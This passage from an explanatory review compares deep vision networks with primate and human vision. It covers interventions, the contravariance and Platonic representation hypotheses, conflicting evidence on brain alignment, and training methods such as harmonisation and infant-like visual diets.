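Researchers can also use the cruder kind of intervention, disabling a part, in animals. The experiments that removed starburst cells from mice and rabbits, or blocked T4 and T5 cells in flies, showed that the animals need these cells to respond to motion, but not how the cells detect it. Doshi and colleagues did a similar experiment in networks by blocking long-range attention, and it supports a similarly limited conclusion.

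A part may matter even if disabling it changes nothing. Suppose a system answers "square" if either its shape unit or its colour unit is active, and a red square activates both. The system still gives the right answer for a red square when either unit is disabled, so someone who tested only one unit at a time would conclude that it needs neither. Disabling both at once would reveal the mistake, but a network with a million units has about 500 billion pairs to test.

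A strong intervention can mislead in the other direction. The solver that adds shape and colour answers "square" if the sum is above zero. Setting its colour signal to −10 makes it answer "circle" to everything, which might wrongly suggest that it uses only colour. Lampinen and colleagues warn about this, and about a bias in what researchers choose to test. Researchers usually choose where to intervene by looking for strong signals in the activity, so they may never test the weak signal of a hard feature.

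An intervention can also cause an error just by putting the solver in an unfamiliar state. For example, setting the colour signal to 0 creates the state that a grey object would produce, and a solver trained only on red and blue objects might fail in that state. Swapping in activity from another real image, as Lepori and colleagues did, reduces this risk, though it can still produce combinations that no image would.

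### Is there only one correct explanation?

More than one description of a network can pass every test. The subtracting network for the two spots has a unit for "at least one" and a unit for "both". One could say that it applies two rules of logic and checks whether only the first holds. One could also say that it counts the lit spots, with one unit for "one or more" and another for "two or more", and answers "different" if the count is exactly one. Both descriptions predict the same result for every input and every possible change to the units, so no experiment on this network could decide between them. But they suggest different guesses about what a similar network would learn from three spots.

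Other rival explanations arise because the researcher chooses how to translate a network's activity into the terms of an explanation, as Geiger and colleagues' test requires. Suppose the translation can be as complicated as the researcher likes, and someone claims that a network has already determined whether two objects are the same in its first layer, which holds little more than the pixels. The translation could compare the objects itself and read "same" from the pixels. Replacing the pixels of a mismatched pair with those of a matching pair would also change the network's answer to "same". The claim would pass both tests even though the translation, not the first layer, compared the objects.

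Researchers therefore restrict the translation. Lepori and colleagues allowed it only to rotate the activity and select which of the resulting dimensions to swap. Critics have argued that even this kind of search can find patterns that the network's own algorithm does not use. Lepori and colleagues reply that the criticism applies when people misuse the method, and they ran a control experiment that supported their interpretation. The translation needs to be too simple to do the task alone, and researchers need to test it on changes they did not use to find it.

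The features that researchers attribute to a network also depend partly on how they look for them. Thasarathan and colleagues used a joint autoencoder to find features that separate autoencoders, each trained on one network, had missed. Braun and colleagues' rewrites can give a network extra hidden units that respond to anything, as long as their outgoing weights are zero. A list of what the network's units detect would then include features that don't affect its answers.

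Some explanations are still better than others. The hand-built curve detectors could have failed to behave like the originals, and swapping red for blue could have left the transformer's answer unchanged. When an explanation passes such tests, they rule out many others, though a few may remain. Lampinen and colleagues add that researchers should start from a full account of what the system does. Anyone who knew that their small network reported two features would notice that the strong signal explained only one, and would keep looking.

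The same tests could show whether two systems share a mechanism at some level of detail. If swapping the colour signal changes two networks' answers in the same way across many images, both fit the description "compares colours", even if their activity barely correlates. Researchers can run this test on two networks with some computing time, but they mostly can't run it on a network and a person, because nobody can replace the activity that represents "blue" in someone's visual cortex with the activity for "red" without changing anything else.

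## Do harder tasks and better performance lead to the same solution?

Solvers could tell squares from circles in many ways partly because the task was easy. Recognising thousands of kinds of object, from any angle and in any light, is much harder, and perhaps only a few strategies can do it. If so, a network that succeeded would resemble the brain even if nobody designed it to.

### The contravariance principle

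In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) describe a contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it. They compare distinguishing two simple shapes on a plain grey background with sorting ImageNet's photographs into a thousand categories. Far more networks can do the first task, so success at it is only weak evidence that a network resembles a brain.

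One task can be defined as harder than another if every system that solves it also solves the other. For example, suppose a solver computes a × shape + b × colour and answers "square" if the result is above zero. To sort red squares from blue circles, a + b must be positive, as it is for half of all pairs of weights. To sort blue squares from red circles as well, a − b must also be positive, and only a quarter of all pairs meet both conditions. Every pair that sorts all four kinds of image also sorts the original two, so sorting all four is the harder task.

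Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology, since adding requirements can only rule systems out. But the remaining systems aren't necessarily alike. For example, infinitely many numbers satisfy x² ≤ 4, and two of them picked at random are about 1.3 apart on average. Only 2 and −2 satisfy the stricter x² = 4, but two random picks from that pair, allowing repeats, are 2 apart on average.

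The definition also ranks few real tasks. A network that can classify ImageNet images may not be able to tell two plain shapes apart, so strictly speaking the definition doesn't cover Cao and Yamins's own example.

They offer the principle as a rule of thumb and point out that similar swimming fins evolved in several lineages. But animals can also share a solution because they inherited it from a common ancestor, even if others would have worked. In that case, a network trained on the same task would have no particular reason to resemble the brain.

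Scientists often simplify a task to make it easier to study, but the principle implies that a simplified task may have solutions with little in common. Cao and Yamins recommend starting with a difficult, natural task instead. The contour images partly support this advice, since BagNet could classify most of them without following a contour.

### From matching layers to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved in *Contravariance Theory* that, under certain conditions, solutions to hard tasks must be alike. They considered two ways the layers of two networks can match. In a linear match, each unit's activity in one network is a weighted sum of the activities of units in the other, plus a constant. In a unit match, each unit has a single counterpart with the same activity, apart from a change of scale.

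They define the hardness of a task for a given layer, m, as the fewest units that a network of a given design must use in that layer to do the task well enough. If a unit replaces negative sums with zero, it counts as used when its sum is positive for some images and negative for others, and the next layer takes input from it. A unit whose sum was always positive would just pass it on, so the nonlinear step would have no effect.

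Suppose the sums that units compute before the nonlinear step match linearly between two networks at two successive layers. Yamins and Nayebi proved that at least m units in the earlier layer then match one to one, where m is the minimum number of units the task requires. If the layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80, at least 80 match.

To see why, suppose one network represents the squares and circles with a unit for shape (+1 for a square, −1 for a circle) and a unit for colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue). Another network uses mixed units, one for shape plus colour and one for shape minus colour.

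| Image | Separate units, before | Separate units, after | Mixed units, before | Mixed units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Blue square | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Red circle | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Blue circle | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 |

Before the nonlinear step, the two networks match linearly. After it, the network with mixed units responds identically to red and blue circles, while the network with separate units still distinguishes them. If that network's next layer adds up its units, it gets 2, 1, 1 and 0, which the mixed network can't produce with any weights. Two networks that still match linearly at the next layer must therefore have had the same units, at least where the nonlinear step mattered.

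### Working back from the last layer

That theorem assumes a linear match at two successive layers. A further theorem needs a match only at the last layer, but it applies only to minimal networks. Roughly, a layer is minimal if it has no redundant units, so each unit's contribution is distinguishable from the others'. If two minimal networks match linearly at the last layer, their units match in the layer before, then in the one before that, all the way back. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. If earlier layers did not match, the nonlinear steps would turn the mismatch into differences that later layers could not undo.

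There are exceptions, such as a group of layers whose effects cancel out. But in minimal networks, these exceptions require such exact combinations of weights that randomly chosen weights would almost never produce one.

In practice, last layers match only approximately, and the error can grow on the way back. If e is the error at the last layer and each step back can multiply it by at most L, then after n steps the share of units that match is at least

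1 − e²L²ⁿ / ((1 − θ)²d),

where θ is how close a match has to be, with 1 meaning perfect. Suppose e is 0.05, L is 2, θ is 0.9 and each layer has 100 units. One layer back, at least 99% of the units match. Five layers back, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated L for real networks.

### What the theorems assume

The networks' last layers have to match, which is a stronger condition than equal accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy but labelled many photographs differently. Two networks can also give a photograph the same label, "cat", but differ in whether they score "dog" or "fox" higher, since training doesn't penalise the difference.

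Nobody knows whether trained networks are close to minimal. Because m concerns the units in a layer, having many more weights than training images doesn't answer the question. Yamins and Nayebi expect networks to use a fair share of their units, since layers are narrow compared with the variety of things in ImageNet. They also point out that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the extra units are useful. Researchers could check by narrowing a layer and retraining the network, or by removing units until accuracy falls.

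The assumption is even more uncertain for brains. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. But neurons are unreliable, and two copies of an unreliable part can be better than one, so there is also pressure towards redundancy. Brains also do much more than name objects, so they may use many neurons for tasks that a network trained on ImageNet never has to do.

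Finally, training doesn't choose weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason for it to favour the rare exceptions to zippering, but they leave the question open. Their view that similar solutions are "probably inevitable" depends on all these assumptions.

Some evidence supports the general idea that harder tasks and better performance lead to the same solution. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study of networks with feedback connections in which harder tasks made the activity of separately trained copies more similar, though their weights became more different. They also predict that, among accurate networks, linear prediction should track behaviour better than representational similarity analysis does. An earlier study found the opposite, but many of its networks were inaccurate or had random filters, which the theory doesn't cover.

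### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Contravariance concerns systems that do the same task. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow and improve, their representations become more alike, even if one learns from photographs and another from text. Photographs and text both describe the same world, so networks that model either one well may end up with similar models of it. For example, a network trained only on text might represent cats as more similar to dogs than to trucks, as a vision network does.

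Part of the apparent trend comes from how researchers measure similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) argued that deeper or wider networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some agreement remained, but only about local structure (roughly, which items lie close together). *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that more capable language models still match vision models better, as long as the captions used to compare them are clean and informative. Even so, a vision network and a language model are still much less alike than two networks of the same kind.

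The hypothesis also implies that better networks should become more similar to the brain, as *The Platonic Brain* (2026) points out. Researchers have tested this extensively for vision.

### Evidence that better networks are more brain-like

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, compared networks with brain scans of people looking at natural photographs. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at predicting both one another's activity and activity in the visual cortex. The researchers reduced every network's activity to 300 numbers per image before comparing, so wider networks had no advantage just from having more units. In areas that respond to bodies, the typical network's predictions reached about 60% of the highest score that noise in the scans allows.

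The pattern held across 51 networks of four designs, though less strongly than within one design. Networks were also still more similar to others of their own design. So the networks are converging, but so far not on a single solution.

Yu and colleagues relate these trends to local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which an image's nearest neighbours spread out in a representation. Doubling the search distance takes in about twice as many neighbours if they lie along a line, four times as many if they lie on a flat surface, and eight times as many if they fill a solid volume. More accurate networks had a lower local dimension, as did networks with more weights or more training images. Yu and colleagues do not yet know why networks with a lower dimension match the brain better.

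*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a similar trend across 594 vision networks, with a correlation of 0.53 between ImageNet accuracy and brain alignment. Accuracy thus accounts for about 28% of the variation in alignment, and alignment rises more slowly at higher accuracy.

Ready-made networks differ in many ways at once, so Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks of their own, varying the design, the size and the number of images. They compared the networks with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT cortex, and with the mistakes primates make when naming objects. Their results fit two curves:

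alignment with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16)

alignment with behaviour = 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. On these curves, alignment with neurons levels off at 0.48, while alignment with behaviour keeps rising towards a perfect score of 1. Halving the distance to the limit takes about 76 times as much computation for neurons and about 100,000 times as much for behaviour, so perfect agreement with behaviour is a very distant extrapolation.

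Training on handwritten digits hardly improved alignment, and photographs of places helped less than varied photographs of objects. The digit result fits the contravariance principle, because many kinds of network can do such an easy task.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the comparison to eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. More accurate networks had higher alignment in all 84 brain regions and sensor groups. The correlation was still 0.67 among ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40% accuracy, and 0.72 among those trained on Ecoset, a collection of everyday objects. However, the gains were small among the top networks, with a small vision transformer averaging 0.529 and a much larger one 0.539.

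### Evidence of a reversal

A cut-off of 40% may hide a change among the most accurate networks. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) plotted ImageNet accuracy against alignment with monkeys' IT neurons for the networks on Brain-Score. The best alignment at each level of accuracy rose until accuracy reached about 70%, then fell. At the peak, networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses.

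Some of this decline may be due to who submits networks to Brain-Score. The network at the turning point came from a Brain-Score workshop. Its makers wanted to better predict activity in the visual cortex, while people who build the most accurate networks mostly have other goals.

Linsley and colleagues' second test is less open to this objection. They compared hundreds of networks from one public library with recordings from monkeys that had looked at different points of a photograph. These recordings gave a map of how strongly neurons respond to each part. Alignment again rose with accuracy and then fell. Of the networks, 111 were about as accurate as the five people who had labelled the same photographs, and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT cortex only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

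Accuracy and training set size were related to alignment among the less accurate networks, but no feature of design or training explained the differences in alignment among the more accurate ones. Linsley and colleagues conclude that what makes recent networks accurate has little to do with how primates see. Alternatively, the best networks may be too similar in accuracy and training for such relationships to be detected.

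### Which parts of the image matter?

Linsley and colleagues think the most accurate networks use information that people don't. They tested this with feature importance maps, which show how much each part of an image matters for recognising what is in it.

People made their maps by playing ClickMe, an online game in which players taught a network to recognise an object by marking the parts of a photograph they thought were most useful. Different people's maps agreed well, and the marked parts helped other people recognise the object more than eye-catching parts did.

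For networks, the researchers calculated how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the network's score for its answer. If brightening a pixel on a dog's ear raises the score for "dog" by 0.02, and brightening a background pixel by the same amount raises it by 0.001, the ear pixel is 20 times as important. They smoothed these values into a map and correlated it with the human map for the same photograph.

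Agreement between the networks' maps and people's maps rose with accuracy at first. It peaked with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose maps captured about half of the variation in people's maps. Agreement then dropped sharply among more accurate networks, which often relied on backgrounds, watermarks or printed labels.

The human and network maps measure slightly different things. People marked what they believed would help, while the networks' maps show sensitivity to tiny changes in the image. Adversarial training, which makes a network resist such changes, may have made the best network's maps look more human than its strategy is. That would exaggerate both the peak and the drop after it.

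### Comparing decisions in monkeys and networks

Researchers can also look for a shared strategy by comparing how strongly two observers lean towards an answer. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) call this strength the decision variable in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. Suppose two observers correctly recognise four photographs of cats. One observer's decision variables for "cat" are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the other's are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Error consistency doesn't measure this difference, because neither observer made a mistake. But their decision variables have a correlation of −1, since the photographs that are easiest for one observer are hardest for the other.

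Qian and colleagues used recordings from the V4 and IT areas of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they found the weighted sum of neurons' activity that best separated the two. This sum was the monkey's decision variable for an image. They did the same with the layer just before each network's output. They then correlated the decision variables across images of a single category, so that two observers would not look similar simply because both could tell cars from chairs.

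Noise in the recordings lowers the correlation. To correct for it, the researchers split each observer's neurons or units in half and measured how well the halves agreed. If two observers have a correlation of 0.3 and the agreement between halves is 0.6 for each, the corrected correlation is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

| Comparison | Average correlation of decision variables |
|---|---|
| Two monkeys | 0.57 |
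| Monkeys and networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys and networks trained on larger collections | 0.24 |

Among the 43 networks with ordinary ImageNet training, the more accurate ones were less like the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70. Adversarial training did not make networks more like the monkeys, although it makes metamers easier for people to recognise and had produced the most human-like importance maps. It did make networks more like each other, with an average correlation of 0.69, so networks can converge on a solution that differs from the brain's.

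The study also helps explain why Geirhos and colleagues found such high error consistency between networks. Their method for converting scores for a thousand ImageNet categories into 16 answers biased the networks' answers towards some categories. When Qian and colleagues fitted a new decoder to the 16 categories, the unusually high agreement largely disappeared.

The comparison with monkeys uses only two animals and 100 neurons from each. The monkeys just looked at the images, so the decision variables show what researchers could best read from their neurons, not choices the animals made.

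### Why do the results conflict?

Gokce and colleagues, Qian and colleagues and Brain-Score all used the IT recordings that Majaj and colleagues published in 2015, so different brain data cannot fully explain why the studies' results differ. Gokce and colleagues used linear prediction and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and alignment with IT neurons in these recordings. Qian and colleagues used decision variables from V4 and IT together and found a correlation of −0.70.

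The choice of recordings affects which network looks best. In Gokce and colleagues' tests of a few additional models, an adversarially trained network did best on recordings mostly from early visual areas, while a vision-language model did best on those that emphasise higher areas.

The choice of networks probably explains part of the conflict. Gokce and colleagues included networks trained on as little as one image per category, and almost any properly trained network should match the brain better than those. Alignment could rise strongly over such a wide range and still fall among the most accurate networks. They give no separate correlation for networks above 70% accuracy, where Linsley and colleagues found the reversal. But they also tested 12 larger ready-made networks, whose alignment broadly followed curves that level off.

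The results also depend on how networks are compared with the brain. Using representational similarity analysis instead of linear prediction weakened Gokce and colleagues' trend but did not reverse it. Höfling and colleagues found that under linear prediction, but not under similarity analysis, networks matched a person's brain as well as another person's brain did. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that a trained network and a random one sometimes predict brain activity equally well while capturing different parts of it. A rising score therefore doesn't guarantee that a network is getting better at capturing the parts that matter for recognition.

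Linear prediction and the correlation between decision variables can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a monkey's neurons carry one cue for telling cars from chairs, and a network carries that cue plus a second one. The monkey's activity can be predicted perfectly from the network's by ignoring the second cue, but the network's activity separates cars from chairs best when both cues are combined. If the cues are equally useful and vary independently within each category, the two decision variables have a correlation of 0.71. If the network's extra cue separates the categories three times as well, the correlation falls to 0.32, while linear prediction remains perfect. Better networks could thus share general features with the brain while relying more and more on other features.

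This cannot explain Linsley and colleagues' results with IT neurons, because that study also used linear prediction. If those results hold for networks trained under the same conditions, the most accurate networks must be losing some features that the brain has, or representing them in a way that linear prediction can't recover.

ImageNet may also be too easy for contravariance to lead networks to the same solution as primates. BagNet showed that a network can do well on it without learning how an object's parts fit together. Networks might gain the last few points of accuracy from watermarks and backgrounds, which are of little use to a primate. Larger collections of photographs did not bring networks' decision variables closer to the monkeys', but adding photographs does not necessarily make a task harder if the same shortcuts still work.

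Cao and Yamins expect solutions to differ wherever the tasks differ, so a reversal would not refute their principle. This makes the principle hard to test, because one can attribute any mismatch to a difference in tasks. A test would need a measure of hardness that doesn't depend on how brain-like the resulting networks are, such as Yamins and Nayebi's m.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training networks under the same conditions to accuracies above and below 70%, and training some of them on a harder task too. Researchers would then compare all the networks with the same brain recordings, predicting brain activity from network activity and the reverse.

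| Explanation | Expected result above 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| The choice of networks caused the reversal | Prediction of the brain levels off or keeps rising |
| Networks add cues that the brain lacks | Networks still predict the brain, but the brain predicts networks less well |
| Networks lose features that the brain has | Networks predict the brain less well |
| ImageNet is too easy | Networks that also learned the harder task match the brain better at the same ImageNet accuracy |

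The most direct test of the extra-cue explanation would be to remove from each network the activity that the brain recordings cannot predict, then recalculate its decision variables. If the extra cues cause the mismatch, the correlation with the monkey should rise. But removing that activity makes any observer more like the monkey, and with only 100 neurons recorded per animal, cues that seem absent from the brain might be in the unrecorded neurons. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the test with a second monkey in place of the network and check whether the network's correlation rises more than the second monkey's.

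## Can networks be trained to see as people do?

Comparing existing networks rarely shows why one resembles people more than another. Training the same network twice, with a single change, is a better way to find the cause. Some researchers also train the network to match human data. Others change the conditions in which the network learns, such as how blurry the images are, and check whether it becomes more human-like without being trained to match people.

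Training a network to match human data can show that its design allows a human-like strategy, but not why people have that strategy, because people weren't trained to match measurements of human vision. If a network becomes more human-like when its training conditions change, that can suggest a reason, provided people learn under similar conditions.

### Copying which parts matter

Harmonised training adds a penalty when a network's feature importance map departs from people's. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used maps from people who had marked the most useful parts of photographs. Training minimises

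cross-entropy + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

where g is the network's map and φ is the human one. Pᵢ is a copy of a map at one of several scales, from sharp to coarse. The function z rescales a map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ⁺ replaces negative values with zero, so only areas of above-average importance count. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two extra terms matter.

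Suppose a map has only four areas: a dog's ear, its muzzle, the grass and the sky. People's values are 3, 3, 1 and 1, which become 1, 1, 0 and 0. A network's values of 10, 30, 30 and 10 become 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the penalty at this scale is √2, or about 1.41. Values of 30, 30, 10 and 10 would give no penalty, because the penalty depends only on the pattern of values.

Harmonised training raised a vision transformer's agreement with human maps from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement between people. The transformer's design stayed the same, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. It is less certain that the penalty caused this gain in accuracy, because Fel and colleagues checked only on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 that their other training settings gave the usual accuracy without it.

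The network had not simply learned to favour the middle of the picture, where people's marks tend to cluster. An average of the human maps matched individual maps more closely than half of 84 ordinary networks did, but even the best of those networks reached only 38%.

The researchers also tested decisions, which the penalty does not cover. People and networks had to tell animals from other things when only some of the important pixels were visible. As more pixels appeared, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did. However, this test is closely related to the training, since a network that relies on the parts people mark should do well when shown those parts.

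Recordings from monkeys are a more independent test. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that six harmonised networks predicted the responses of IT neurons better than the best of 135 other networks did. They concluded that training is a bigger obstacle than design, which is reasonable because harmonising doesn't change a network's design. But each monkey saw only 14 photographs, and the neurons were in areas that respond strongly to faces. People tend to mark animals' faces, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere in IT cortex.

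### Copying what looks similar

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained networks on people's sense of which objects belong together. They started with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices like those Avitan and Golan used. These covered only 1,854 pictures, so the researchers first adjusted one large network to predict the choices, including how unsure people were. They then used this "teacher" network to estimate which photograph was the odd one out in each of ten million sets of three from ImageNet, and trained other networks to reproduce its probabilities.

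The loss for each set was Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for an option and q is the learning network's. If the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the learning network gives one third to each, the loss is about 0.30. The loss is zero only if the learning network's probabilities match the teacher's exactly, so the network also has to learn which options are close in probability.

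The researchers then collected new human judgements. The table shows how often several kinds of network picked the same odd one out as most people did. A network guessing at random would match by chance 33% of the time.

| Pictures to compare | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

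Networks could exceed the agreement among people because their target was the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than one person's. The networks also became unsure about the sets that people took longest to judge. For very different categories, the correlation between network uncertainty and human response time rose to about 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18, though the networks' training did not include response times.

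Accuracy mostly improved too. The networks did better in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had one labelled example per category, and they gained up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them.

Before the training, one transformer placed lizards near plants and fruit, which can share their colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. Such a network might still recognise a lizard by its scales rather than its shape, because similarity judgements concern the result of recognition more than the cues that lead to it.

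### Teaching only broad categories

A network can come closer to human similarity judgements without being trained on them. In *An extremely coarse feedback signal is sufficient for learning human-aligned visual representations*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks similar to AlexNet on the same ImageNet photographs with the same settings. They changed only the labels, replacing the usual thousand categories with 2 to 64.

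The labels came from the directions in which another network's activity varied most across the photographs. Splitting the photographs at the median along one direction gives two categories, and using n directions gives 2ⁿ. In CLIP's activity, the first direction separated natural objects from manufactured ones. Three directions give eight categories, so each label carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 for a thousand categories.

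The network's distances had a correlation of 0.58 with people's when it was trained on eight categories, and 0.39 when it was trained on a thousand. Networks trained with broad labels on about 1% of the photographs also beat the thousand-category network trained on all of them. In macaque IT cortex and the human ventral stream, training on eight categories was enough to match the thousand-category network's alignment with the brain. Two categories were enough in V1, but that result is uninformative because an untrained network did even better there.

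Part of the gain in similarity may come from how strongly the networks represent broad groups. People's judgements clearly separate animals, food and vehicles, so a network that also separates them widely will score well even if its finer distinctions are poor. Mehta and Bonner also used linear prediction, which can strengthen weak signals. On this measure, networks trained with eight broad categories came close to the thousand-category network in predicting ventral stream responses, and those trained with 32 matched it.

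Accuracy is hard to compare because the tasks differ. A network trained to recognize eight categories can't name a dog's breed without more training, and Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people must also learn finer distinctions.

The experiment also weakens the idea that a harder task always makes a network more human-like. Mehta and Bonner found that training on just ten broad categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, made networks more similar to humans than training on the original thousand did. A network that can sort photographs into the thousand categories could also sort them into the ten by merging its answers, so the ten-category task is easier by Cao and Yamins's definition.

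Broad labels still have to be meaningful, since labels based on raw pixels, which reflect properties such as brightness, produced much lower alignment. Labels from CLIP can also bring in human knowledge, because CLIP learned from captions that people wrote. But labels from DINOv3, which learned without captions or categories, also led to greater human similarity than the thousand-category labels when there were at least eight DINOv3 labels.

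A baby would need some other source for such labels. Mehta and Bonner suggest that areas outside the visual cortex might supply them, and cite evidence that the visual cortex distinguishes several categories by two months of age. This evidence makes it plausible that babies have broad categories early, but it doesn't show that those categories train the rest of vision.

### Growing up with blurry eyes

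Newborns see a blurry, low-contrast world with little colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They altered a network's training images to follow human sight from birth to age 25. They blurred the early images, reduced their colour and removed faint patterns, then gradually relaxed all three limits.

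The third limit relies on the fact that any image is a sum of striped patterns, from broad to fine. At a simulated age of t months, the researchers removed every pattern with power below

T = Pβ(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

where P is the power of the strongest pattern, C is people's contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are constants. If β is 0.0002, C is 0.5 and t is less than λ, the network loses every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. When C reaches 0.9 and t is twice λ, the threshold is ten times lower.

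The researchers trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs of everyday objects. With ordinary training, it had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A mild version of the diet raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The strongest version raised shape bias to 90%, which is within the human range.

Removing faint patterns had the largest effect. It raised shape bias to 73% on its own, compared with 41% for blur alone and 44% for blur and reduced colour together. Faint patterns mostly carry texture, while strong, broad ones carry an object's overall form. Shape bias was also lower when the researchers shuffled the order of the simulated ages.

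This is closer to unprompted human-like behaviour than harmonised training is, since the network never saw a human answer to a cue-conflict image. Human behaviour still influenced the settings, because the researchers tried different strengths and speeds of development on a smaller collection and selected versions partly for their shape bias. They then used the same settings on larger collections and eight other designs, and shape bias rose in every case, so the effect doesn't depend on tuning each network separately.

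Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained networks on a related diet without labels. The networks watched videos of objects that went from grey to colour and from blurry to sharp, and learned to represent neighbouring frames similarly. This made recognition more robust to altered images. Using the diet for the first 30% of training, then switching to ordinary images while still teaching the networks to represent neighbouring frames similarly, also improved object recognition and depth perception over ordinary training. The study didn't simulate contrast sensitivity, so at least some benefits of an infant-like diet don't require it.

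Even if a network trained on this diet matched human shape bias perfectly, that would show only that the diet can produce the bias, not that it does so in children. Training on photographs restyled as paintings also raises shape bias, but it is not a plausible explanation of why children prefer shape. Lu and colleagues point to children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognising how parts are arranged even after surgery. This fits the idea that early blurry vision helps, but cataracts also deprive children of much of the detail that other babies see, so the missing blurry phase may not be the cause.

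### Looking around

Most of these networks still receive a whole image at once. Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, instead gave networks a series of small glimpses of a scene. A fixed, pretrained network turned each glimpse into a list of numbers, and a second network learned to predict the numbers for the next glimpse. The second network was trained without labels or captions, but a program that imitates human eye movements chose the glimpses, so the training conditions were partly copied from people.

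The researchers trained four versions of the network, with or without a memory of earlier glimpses and with or without information about where the next glimpse would be. They compared the four networks with brain scans of people looking at 515 scenes. Adding memory raised the share of variation explained in higher visual areas by about 3 percentage points on average. Adding information about the next location lowered it by about 4 points in networks without memory and had mixed effects in networks with memory.

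The version with both additions, a memory of earlier glimpses and the location of the next one, was the best at predicting glimpses. But it matched the brain less well than the version with memory alone when both used the researchers' main pretrained network. Better performance on a task that people plausibly do can therefore make a network less brain-like, even when the images and most of the design stay the same.

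Networks can also learn where to look. Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, built a network with a sharp centre of gaze that it can move. It samples an image along rings that get further apart towards the edge of its view, and stores what it finds in a map-like memory. Training rewards it for naming objects or labelling the parts of a scene, and uses no human eye movements.

The network learned to look at informative places and avoid those it had just visited, as people do. It was more accurate than versions trained to look at random places, even when those versions were tested with its learned sequence of glimpses. The network had evidently adapted its processing to where it looked. These results suggest that training on a task with sharp vision in only part of the view is enough to produce some human-like eye movements.

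A network can develop a sharp centre through training. Hassler and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Cheung and colleagues in which a network learned to distribute a limited number of sampling points. It packed them closely in the centre and spread them out towards the edge, but only when it could move its gaze but not zoom. This suggests a reason for the layout of the human retina, since people can't zoom either. The layout may still have evolved for other reasons, such as the amount of processing that a sharp image everywhere would require.

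### Does one gain bring others?

If a single human strategy lay behind all these measures, a network that became more like people on one measure should become more like them on the others. Harmonised training fits this prediction best, because it made networks' importance maps and decisions more like people's and improved their prediction of IT neurons. Linsley and colleagues add that harmonised networks respond to adversarial changes more as people do.

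Gains in shape bias carry over less well to other tasks. Lu and colleagues tested networks on scenes whose contents form abstract shapes that people recognise easily. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 9% of the images, and one trained on restyled photographs named it in 14%, despite its high shape bias. With the mildest developmental diet the figure was 16%, and with the strongest it was 36%. Networks therefore learned more about overall form from the diet than from restyled photographs, but those that matched people's shape bias still recognised far fewer shapes than people do.

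A better comparison would be to train copies of one network, each with a different method, and run the same tests on all of them, including some that no method was designed to improve, such as visual anagrams and error consistency. If harmonised training improved the anagram score, for example, training the network to rely on the parts that people mark would also have led it to use their arrangement. If the score didn't improve, the network could be relying on the same parts as people but still combining them differently.

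## What can a system that sees differently teach about vision?

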